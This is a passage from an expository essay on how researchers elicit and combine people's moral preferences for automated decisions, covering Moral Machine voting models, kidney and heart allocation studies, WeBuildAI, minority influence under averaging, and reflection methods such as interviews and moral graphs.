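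Participants compared policies by the number of life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and, for each of six age groups, the chances of getting a bed and of surviving. Someone who didn't want to neglect the elderly could therefore see whether a policy neglected them, which she couldn't have seen from a choice between two patients.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people which patient should get an organ confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare the long-run results of allocation systems, including deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant, and equity. Each person answered about 40 questions. The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each result, combined the weights, and searched by computer for a policy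 that scored well under the combined weights.

By this measure, current US policy achieved 66% of what would have been possible with perfect hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95%. The computer found a policy that serves the stated goals much better, but this comparison doesn't test whether participants would still endorse it after seeing which patients it passes over.

The method also depends on which results the researchers list. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that more of each result is always better and that its weight stays the same however much of it there already is. In the car example, the method could represent a wish for an even split if the list included "how equally men and women survive", but not if it contained only "the share of crashes in which the woman survives", because a higher share would always count as better.

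A list of results also leaves out how the machine reaches its decisions. A car that chooses its victims by coin toss and a car that identifies each person's sex and alternates between men and women will kill both equally often. Anyone who objects to the second car because it uses people's sex to decide can't express that objection by comparing death rates.

### Asking for the priorities first

Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning, a method that combines questions about rules with questions about cases. A program first asks the person to describe in her own words how the machine should and shouldn't behave. It turns each of these priorities into a mathematical score for whole rules, such as the formula for the 55% target. It then asks her to compare options in single cases and uses her answers to estimate how much weight each priority has. It can also ask why she chose as she did,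 add any new priority she mentions, and reinterpret her earlier answers in light of it.

This would help the respondent with the 55% target. Once the program accounts for her concern with shares, it can treat her two answers in favour of the woman as a slight tilt away from an even split, and choose a rule that kills men and women equally often.

Nobody appears to have tested this yet. Flanigan and Si present it as a proposal, and their simulations cover only priorities that people can apply to each case separately. The hardest step may be turning words into formulas. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule is better the more often it saves the larger group, or that a rule is unacceptable if it ever fails to do so. The person may not know which she means. Flanigan and Si suggest that the program should keep such readings open and ask further questions when the difference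 would affect its choice.

The study of heart transplants gives a small reason to be cautious about written explanations. Participants could explain their choices in their own words, but language models given these explanations and the participants' answers predicted choices no better than the simple weights did. However, those choices were between lists of long-run results, where a person's reasons may have added little to what the weights captured.

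Even a program that has a complete list of a person's priorities can't learn how much weight she gives to a priority whose reasons cancel out in every single case, however many single cases it asks about. For the respondent who mostly wants equal deaths, it would have to ask about whole rules, such as whether she prefers a car that always stays on course to one that always saves the woman. If she prefers the first, equal deaths must make up more than a third of what she cares about.

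## Combining many people's answers into one rule

People differ in how much weight they give to equal deaths, age and numbers, so a researcher who knew each person's weights exactly would still not have a single rule. A manufacturer that wants one for its cars has to combine the weights, and the method it uses can change whom the cars save.

### From 1.3 million voters to one set of weights

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from the Moral Machine to build a system that could choose for a car. It works in four steps:

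1. **Collect choices.** The data contained 18,254,285 forced choices by 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each.
2. **Fit a model for each voter.** The model describes each outcome by 23 features, including how many girls or elderly men are in the group and whether they are crossing legally. It estimates the voter's weight for each feature, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The chance that the voter chooses outcome *x* over outcome *z* is Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a probability.
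3. **Summarise the voters.** The system averages all the voters' weights, feature by feature.
4. **Decide new dilemmas.** The system treats the averaged model as an electorate and holds a simulated vote on the outcomes available to the car.

In the last step, the car only has to compare average scores. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with this model, the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under most common voting rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the method to other definitions of when one outcome beats another, including majority preference, and showed that the same outcome wins.

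However, the averaged model can choose differently from a majority of the voters. Suppose a car can save either one child or two adults, and three voters each give an adult a weight of 1. One of them gives a child a weight of 6, and the other two give a child a weight of 1. The average weight for a child is about 2.7, which is more than the two adults' combined weight of 2, so the car saves the child even though two of the three voters would have saved the adults.

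In this model, the voter with a weight of 6 would save the child almost every time, while each of the others would save the adults about 84% of the time. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who choose more predictably, whether or not they care more.

Such conflicts seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. When Noothigattu and colleagues simulated a vote among the individual models, the averaged model picked the same winner in 98.2% of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore changed little, but the individual models could still be wrong. The researchers couldn't check this because nobody knows what the 1.3 million real voters would have decided together.

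The individual models may be unreliable, because 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. In tests with artificial voters and only 10 features, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to a related project on food donations, in which many voters answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted about 90% of choices.

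They also expect much of the noise from hasty or uninformed answers to cancel out across voters. Boerstler and colleagues measured how often individuals change their answers but did not test whether the combined result is more stable. Random mistakes should cancel out in such a large sample, but combining answers will not remove a distortion that most people share, such as the tendency to save the woman in a forced choice despite wanting equal treatment.

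Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only when the car can't avoid a crash and the law doesn't settle what to do. They also want to add ethical principles over time, with the vote as a fallback. One of those principles could be a ban on considering people's sex, but someone other than the voters would have to write it, because the voters had no way to ask for it.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

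*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gave public preferences a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that provides the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers used people's moral preferences only to break these ties.

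The researchers began by asking 100 people which characteristics of patients should and should not count. Age was the most popular answer: 80 people said it should count and 10 said it should not, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Drinking and other health behaviour came second, and general health third. Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, these people could object to a feature before anyone had to choose between patients. But the researchers considered only features that had more supporters than objectors, so the 10 people who objected to age had no further influence.

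Another 289 people then made forced choices between all 28 pairs of eight fictional patients. The researchers pooled the answers and used a Bradley-Terry model to score each patient:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

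In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the algorithm used these scores. But when it used them, patients like the one in the top row were nearly twice as likely to find a match as patients like the one in the bottom row. Almost all of the effect was on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

The scores do not measure how much each patient's life is worth, and Noothigattu and colleagues criticised Freedman and colleagues for using them as if they did. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much. A similar objection applies to Noothigattu and colleagues' own averages, since they also infer the size of a voter's weights from how predictably she chooses.

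The objection matters little when the scores only break ties. Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed. The objection would matter much more if an exchange used the scores to decide how many people to save. One healthy 30-year-old scores 1.000, while four 30-year-olds with skin cancer in remission have a combined score of 0.944, so the exchange would save one person instead of four. Freedman and colleagues refused to use the scores this way because they had never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients.

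### The option that was not on the ballot

Combining answers can't restore an option that the survey left out. Suppose 100 people rank three rules for cars:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Save the young | Ignore age | Save the old |
| 15 | Save the old | Ignore age | Save the young |
| 45 | Ignore age | Save the young | Save the old |

A forced choice between saving the young and saving the old leaves out the option of ignoring age, so the 45 people in the bottom row have to give their second choice. The young win by 85 to 15, but this overstates support for a car that favours them. If ignoring age were an option, it would beat saving the young by 60 to 40 and saving the old by 85 to 15.

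The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built would not arrive at a rule that ignores age either. Its vote is between the outcomes of one crash, in which either the child or the pensioner dies. Ignoring age is a property of the whole rule, so it can't be a candidate. The 85 people who save the young when forced to choose would all get models with a positive weight on youth, so the car would save the child.

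If all 100 people voted for their favorite of the three rules, ignoring age would win with 45 votes. It would also be true that 55% of people want cars to consider age, because 40 want to save the young and 15 want to save the old. A policymaker who read only that figure could conclude that most people oppose ignoring age, although 60 of the 100 prefer it to saving the young.

### How much people care

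The rankings reveal the 60–40 majority for ignoring age, but not how much either side cares. Suppose the same people also rate each rule from 0 to 100:

| People | Save the young | Ignore age | Save the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 45 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 15 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| **Average** | **70** | **44** | **15** |

Saving the young now comes first by a wide margin. The 60 people who would rather ignore age prefer that option by only 10 points, while the other 40 prefer saving the young by 80. Whether a majority with a mild preference should override a minority with a strong one is a moral question, and people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about it. A researcher who counts only choices or rankings sides with the majority, perhaps without noticing.

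An approval vote asks people to mark every option they find acceptable. If these 100 people accept any rule they rate at 50 or more, saving the young beats ignoring age by 100 votes to 60. If they accept only rules they rate at 55 or more, ignoring age wins by 60 votes to 40. Unlike a ranking, an approval vote shows which rules people find acceptable, but a small change in the rating they require can reverse the result.

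Averaging ratings also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Perhaps the 40 people in the top row like to use the ends of the scale. Suppose their ratings of 100, 20 and 0 are equivalent to 60, 52 and 50 from the others. After that correction, ignoring age wins by an average of 57 to 54. The ratings alone can't show whether the correction is right. Stretching everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 100 wouldn't settle it, because that assumes everyone cares equally about the outcome, and the ratings were supposed to measure how much each person cares.

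Adding up ratings also rewards exaggeration. If the 60 people who prefer to ignore age rated ignoring age at 100 and saving the young at 0, ignoring age would win by an average of 68 to 40. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) remove this incentive by reducing each person's preferences to a vote for one side in each decision, but the result no longer reflects how much people care. The method also calculates each vote from the person's weights instead of having her vote on the case herself.

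Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. In the table above, if nobody may get a rule they rate below 30, the only rule left is saving the young. The researchers illustrate their methods with real people's preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. But they assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of features, and adding these sums together requires assuming that they are comparable between people.

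### How much influence a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what happens to minorities when a system averages people's weights. They used two groups of hypothetical voters, with everyone in a group having the same weights. One can picture each group's weights as an arrow, with both arrows the same length so that neither group counts for more per person. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree about whom to save. At 90 degrees, they disagree about half of all dilemmas.

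The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. If the voters answer truthfully, the minority's share of the disputes is

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

Take a minority of 30% whose arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's. The average points 0.7 units in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, which puts it about 23 degrees from the majority. The minority therefore wins 23/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. The same formula gives these results for other angles:

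| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree about | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 33% | 28% |
| 90 degrees | 50% | 26% |
| 150 degrees | 83% | 13% |

The 30% minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and it loses most when the groups disagree most often. Averaging still treats the minority better than a separate majority vote on each dilemma, in which it would lose every dispute.

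That advantage can disappear if people answer strategically. In the 90-degree case, the majority can shift its reported weights about 25 degrees from its true ones, away from the minority's, which pulls the average back to exactly what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no stable outcome.

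Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer this way, because their answers didn't control any real cars. People might do so in a survey that a government had promised to follow, though this would be harder with forced choices than in the model, where people report their weights directly.

Using the median weight for each feature instead of the average makes it harder for one person to manipulate the result. But if there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority never wins a dispute. Feffer and colleagues also consider picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody then has a reason to lie about their preferences, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. However, if a manufacturer picked one person for its whole fleet, the minority would have a 30% chance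 of winning every dispute and would otherwise win none. If each car picked a new person in each crash, two identical crashes could end differently.

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) tested a similar idea in simulations. Whenever a patient and donor joined the exchange, the program drew a new set of weights from a distribution fitted to the 289 people's answers. With this method, the patients who received kidneys had a typical rank of 3.24 out of 8 under the drawn preferences, where 1 is best. The rank was 3.66 when the exchange used a single list of scores and 4.06 when it ignored personal characteristics. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because the ranks came from the same drawn preferences that guided its matches.

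Instead of looking for one winning rule, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options society should refuse to accept. They argue that counting approvals isn't enough, because the count is the same whether the people who disapprove object only mildly or form a united minority with a strong objection. In their model, voters therefore both rank the options and mark those they approve of. One of their methods lets a group that makes up a share *s* of the voters block an option if

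- nobody in the group approves of it, and
- everyone in the group prefers more than 1 − *s* of all the options to it.

In the 100-person example, the 40 people who most want to save the young can block a rule of always saving the old if none of them approves of it. To block it, they need to prefer more than 60% of the options to it, and they prefer two of the three (67%). The 15 people who most want to save the old can't block any option, because they would need to prefer more than 85% of the options to it.

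The proofs partly rely on constructed electorates, in which a minority and a majority rank all the options in opposite orders. Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on five datasets covering political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions. In every dataset, methods that don't guarantee principles such as minority protection violated them in practice.

A group's power to block an option also depends on how the researcher writes the list of options. Suppose the researcher splits "ignore age" into five versions, such as staying on course or tossing a coin. The 15 people who most want to save the old now prefer six of the seven options (86%) to saving the young, so they can block saving the young if none of them approves of it. Dong and colleagues recommend a variant that also takes into account how many voters approve of the option being blocked.

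## Interviews, reasons and discussion: do forced choices match considered preferences?

Even a fair method of combining people's answers can produce a rule they would reject, if the answers don't match what they want after thinking it over. Researchers could test for this directly by asking the same people again after they have reflected. They could also fit a model to a person's forced choices, show her how it decides, and ask whether she accepts it.

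Hardly any studies ask the same people twice or give them new arguments or information in between. Bigman and Gray gave their two formats to different people, and had no earlier answers from the people who chose between two cars. The Moral Machine's slider answers came from people who had just made forced choices, and the gap between the two on social status suggests that some of them disagreed with their own choices. But they saw no new arguments or information before using the sliders.

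### Choosing between two models of oneself

WeBuildAI, a project whose results appeared in 2019, comes closest to a direct test. Its researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers take donated food to organisations that feed people. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped to build a program that recommends where each donation should go. Fifteen people completed the whole procedure:

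1. Each person made 40 to 50 forced choices between two possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the features to these choices.
2. The person then wrote a rule by giving points to each feature, tried it on a few pairs of recipients and adjusted it.
3. Anyone who wanted to update the fitted model could make another 50 to 100 forced choices. Thirteen people did.
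4. The researchers showed the person graphs of both models without saying which was which. They went through every case, out of 50 new ones, in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own choice. The person then picked the model that better represented their thinking.

After hours of thinking about the problem, ten people picked the model fitted to their choices and five picked the rule they had written from their stated principles. This is evidence in favour of forced choices, but with only 15 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who preferred the fitted model runs from about 42% to 85%.

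Some people who picked the fitted model thought it weighed the features more smoothly and with more nuance than their own rules. Those rules often worked in steps, such as giving no points below a certain poverty rate and full points above it. One manager had written a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices had put more weight on travel time. She decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, and kept the fitted model.

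Four of the five who preferred their own rule thought it weighed the features better. The fitted models had sometimes learned patterns that people disagreed with, such as giving ever more weight to larger organisations. The fifth, from a recipient organisation, preferred his own rule, which predicted 76% of his new choices, to a fitted model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. Selecting a model by predictive accuracy alone would have given him the one he rejected.

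The procedure favoured the fitted model in two ways. Many people had built it last, so it reflected their most recent thinking. Also, 13 of the 15 had updated their models after writing a rule, so at least eight of the ten winning models included choices made after that reflection. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing his rule he decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the new comparisons to check whether he could apply that view consistently. The result is therefore better evidence about the choices of people who have already worked out a rule than about a visitor's first 13 clicks on the Moral Machine.

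Before picking a model, people also saw how often each one had predicted their new choices. Among the 14 people with complete results, the average was 83% for the fitted models and 78% for the written rules. This measure assumes that forced choices are the correct answers, and a direct test should examine that assumption. The last question was also a forced choice, because people only chose which of the two models was better.

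WeBuildAI's design also avoided some of the problems with surveys about self-driving cars. Its features came from earlier interviews with people connected to the charity. The researchers left out recipients' addresses and types, which might have revealed the race, sex or age of their clients, so nobody had to choose on those grounds. They also listed how much food each recipient had received recently, so someone who wanted fair shares could act on that in a single comparison, unlike a car survey respondent who wants men and women to die equally often.

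The project also found that what the charity had been doing differed from what people wanted. Under human dispatchers, the half of the recipients who got the least food received about 5% of donations. When the researchers combined the individual models by a vote and applied them to 1,760 past donations, that half received about 20%, and the typical journey was slightly shorter. The researchers attributed the old pattern partly to dispatchers' tendency to think of organisations they had used recently. Here, answers to hypothetical questions were probably a better guide to people's considered preferences than their real behaviour.

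### What people say while they choose

WeBuildAI shows which model people picked but gives only brief reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) looked at the reasoning more closely by interviewing 20 Americans from an online panel about who should get a kidney. The interviewers told them to imagine they were on a hospital committee designing the allocation rules.

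Before showing participants any patients, the interviewers asked which features should and should not count. Almost everyone said, without prompting, that features such as race, gender and religion should not count. Participants can't express this objection through forced choices.

Participants then explained which patient they chose in each of three pairs. The first pair differed for each person and presented a conflict between two features that they had called relevant. The other two pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

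Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had said that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some ignored small differences, and others counted dependents only if they were young.

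To see how this causes errors, suppose a person gives the same weight to having at least one dependent as to six extra years of life, and no weight to further dependents.

| First patient | Second patient | Whom she chooses | What a weighted sum needs to agree with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years gained, 1 dependent | 15 years gained, no dependents | First | Each dependent counts for more than 5 years |
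| 10 years gained, 4 dependents | 15 years gained, 1 dependent | Second | Each dependent counts for less than 1.7 years |

No single weight fits both choices, so a model that adds up years and dependents must get one of them wrong, however many questions she answers. Keswani and colleagues found a similar problem in their 2024 simulations. The program's errors remained relatively high when it fitted a weighted sum to the choices of a simulated person who followed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

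The error in this example comes from the model, since her forced choices are perfectly accurate. A model that allowed for thresholds could fit them, but more flexible models usually need more answers. The WeBuildAI researchers also tried decision trees and neural networks, but the weighted sum predicted people's choices best. A threshold may also be a shortcut that people would give up, as some participants did when they preferred the smoother model to their own rule.

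Participants' reasons matter most when a machine handles a case unlike those in the survey. Some participants considered a patient's past drinking because it might predict how well the patient would look after a new kidney, while others considered it because they held patients responsible for past conduct. Both groups might make the same choices in a survey, and those choices might give drinking the same weight. But if a patient had since recovered from alcoholism, the first group would have little reason to count her past drinking against her, while the second group still might.

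While explaining their reasoning, four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature should count. One first said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said that more information about the patients could change their decision.

It is hard to say how often such changes would alter the final choice, because each person judged only three pairs, two of them selected for being difficult, and the interviewers didn't ask for new answers at the end. When people explain a choice, they can also come up with reasons that played no part in it. The interviews give good evidence about what a weighted sum leaves out, but they don't test such a model directly, because nobody fitted one to the participants' choices and asked the participants whether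 they accepted it.

Three of the 20 participants thought their own judgement might be biased, for example because they were parents and favoured patients with dependents, and they hoped an AI would be more objective. A model that reproduced their choices perfectly would also reproduce the bias they wanted to avoid. Seventeen participants wanted AI to be used cautiously in allocating kidneys, with substantial human oversight, a view they could not express by choosing which of two patients should get a kidney.

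### Choosing without knowing who you are

Some experiments guide people's reflection more closely. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) used a device associated with the philosopher John Rawls, asking participants to consider what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. Participants then answered the ordinary version of the same dilemma, while a comparison group answered it without this exercise.

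Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, the exercise made people more likely to favour the greater good. The dilemmas included a policy decision about self-driving cars, a medical case and a real choice between charities. The researchers tested other explanations, including anchoring and general perspective-taking, and concluded that these could not account for the effect. People's answers without reflection can therefore differ from those they would give after a few minutes of structured thought.

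However, the exercise favours some moral views over others. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. Someone who is equally likely to be any of these ten people has a 90% chance of surviving if the car sacrifices the passenger, and only a 10% chance if it doesn't, so a self-interested person would choose to save more people. A person who thinks that a car owes special protection to its passenger could reasonably object that the exercise has removed the relationship she cares about.

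The veil also gives no guidance in the dilemma about the man and the woman. Someone behind the veil who is equally likely to be the man or the woman has a 50% chance of surviving whether the car always saves women, always saves men or tosses a coin. People who want the car to ignore sex must have some other reason, such as an objection to treating one sex as worth less.

### Methods that collect reasons

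Other methods start from people's views and then test or refine them without fixing the type of reasoning in advance. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) proposed one in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies*, using the Moral Machine as their example. Reflective equilibrium means adjusting one's judgements about cases and one's general principles until they fit together. In the collective version, policymakers compare data on public attitudes with people's behaviour and with competing ethical principles, look for a coherent position, and may set aside attitudes they can't justify.

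Several ethical theories support the public's preference for saving more lives. But its preference for saving high-status people conflicts with the principle that everyone's life counts equally, so policymakers could discard it. Public attitudes would count for more where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus.

Savulescu and colleagues treat lay preferences as evidence to weigh, not as decisive, although Paulo and colleagues list their work among those that question whether these preferences should inform policy on such crashes. Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for using survey data rather than reporting an experiment on respondents. Much of the reflection can take place without the people who answered the survey, so they might reject the resulting policy even if it is coherent.

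The moral graph keeps more of the reflection with the participants. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) introduced it in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* as a way to decide how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. It works in three steps:

1. A language model interviews each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its reply, and summarises the answer as a value.
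2. Participants see pairs of values, with a story about someone who moves from one to the other, and judge whether that person has become wiser.
3. The researchers draw an arrow from one value to another when enough participants see the move as a gain in wisdom. The values that attract the most support through these arrows become the guide for that situation.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not come out on top. This is encouraging for a method that has to choose between people's values, but it doesn't show that participants would approve of the chatbot's actual replies. The language model also wrote the summaries and stories, so its wording may have influenced which values seemed wiser.

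AI companies have gathered public views with simpler methods. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants could propose short statements and vote on other people's, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. This format lets people add options that the organisers hadn't thought of. But questions about one principle at a time, including these votes, don't show what people want when popular principles conflict.

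In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible chatbot answers and explain their views. It then compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements, but the company decided which of the proposed changes to adopt. The explanations helped show why people preferred an answer. However, like Anthropic's exercise, the project was designed to gather public input, and it did not test whether people would keep their first choices after reflection.

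Methods that collect reasons also take far more time per person. The four WeBuildAI sessions took each participant about four hours, and the kidney interviews produced only three choices per person. Such studies therefore tend to be small, and people who volunteer for several hours of discussion may differ from those who don't. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to ordinary surveys, which would gather some respondents' reasons without the need to interview everyone.

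They also suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. Discussion can bring up facts and objections that nobody would have thought of alone. In a small example from WeBuildAI, a staff member who saw the volunteers' models realised that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed, and began to question how much weight she gave it herself.

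But people in a group may also change their answers to avoid standing out, or because one member speaks well. A facilitator can influence them by choosing which questions to ask and when to move on. Sharing everyone's views doesn't always increase trust. One WeBuildAI volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to the features she cared about most, though she still considered the program fair.

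### How to run a direct test

A better test would begin with forced-choice questions about cars, some of them repeated. The researchers would then randomly assign people to two groups. One group would learn what each rule does across thousands of crashes, see options such as ignoring people's sex, and discuss arguments on each side. The other would do an unrelated task for the same length of time. A few weeks later, both groups would answer the original questions again, along with versions that let them choose a third option or say they are undecided.

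The second group is necessary because people change their answers even without discussion. If 20% of answers changed without discussion, which is roughly the rate for difficult kidney choices, and 35% changed after a discussion, the discussion would have raised the rate by 15 percentage points. A researcher with only the first group would attribute all 35% to reflection.

The direction of the changes also matters. When people waver at random, some switch from the man to the woman and others switch the other way, so the totals may barely change. If most of the people who discussed the question reject both answers and say that the car should ignore sex, the original format left out the answer they wanted.

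The researchers would also show each person several rules without saying where they came from, including one fitted to her own choices, one fitted to a stranger's, and one that ignores personal features. She would rate how acceptable each rule is and could reject them all. The stranger's rule is included because rules fitted to different people often agree, as they did in the kidney study, so someone might approve of any sensible-looking rule. If people approved of their own rules no more often than strangers' rules, their approval would be weak evidence that the survey had captured their individual views.

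Even this test couldn't prove that people's later answers are closer to the truth. A skilled speaker can talk someone out of a sound intuition, and a person may accept a rule because she is tired of arguing. Researchers could look for such effects by using several facilitators, changing the order of the arguments, and asking again months later. If similar groups keep reaching different conclusions depending on who leads the discussion, people may have no settled preference for a forced choice to match.
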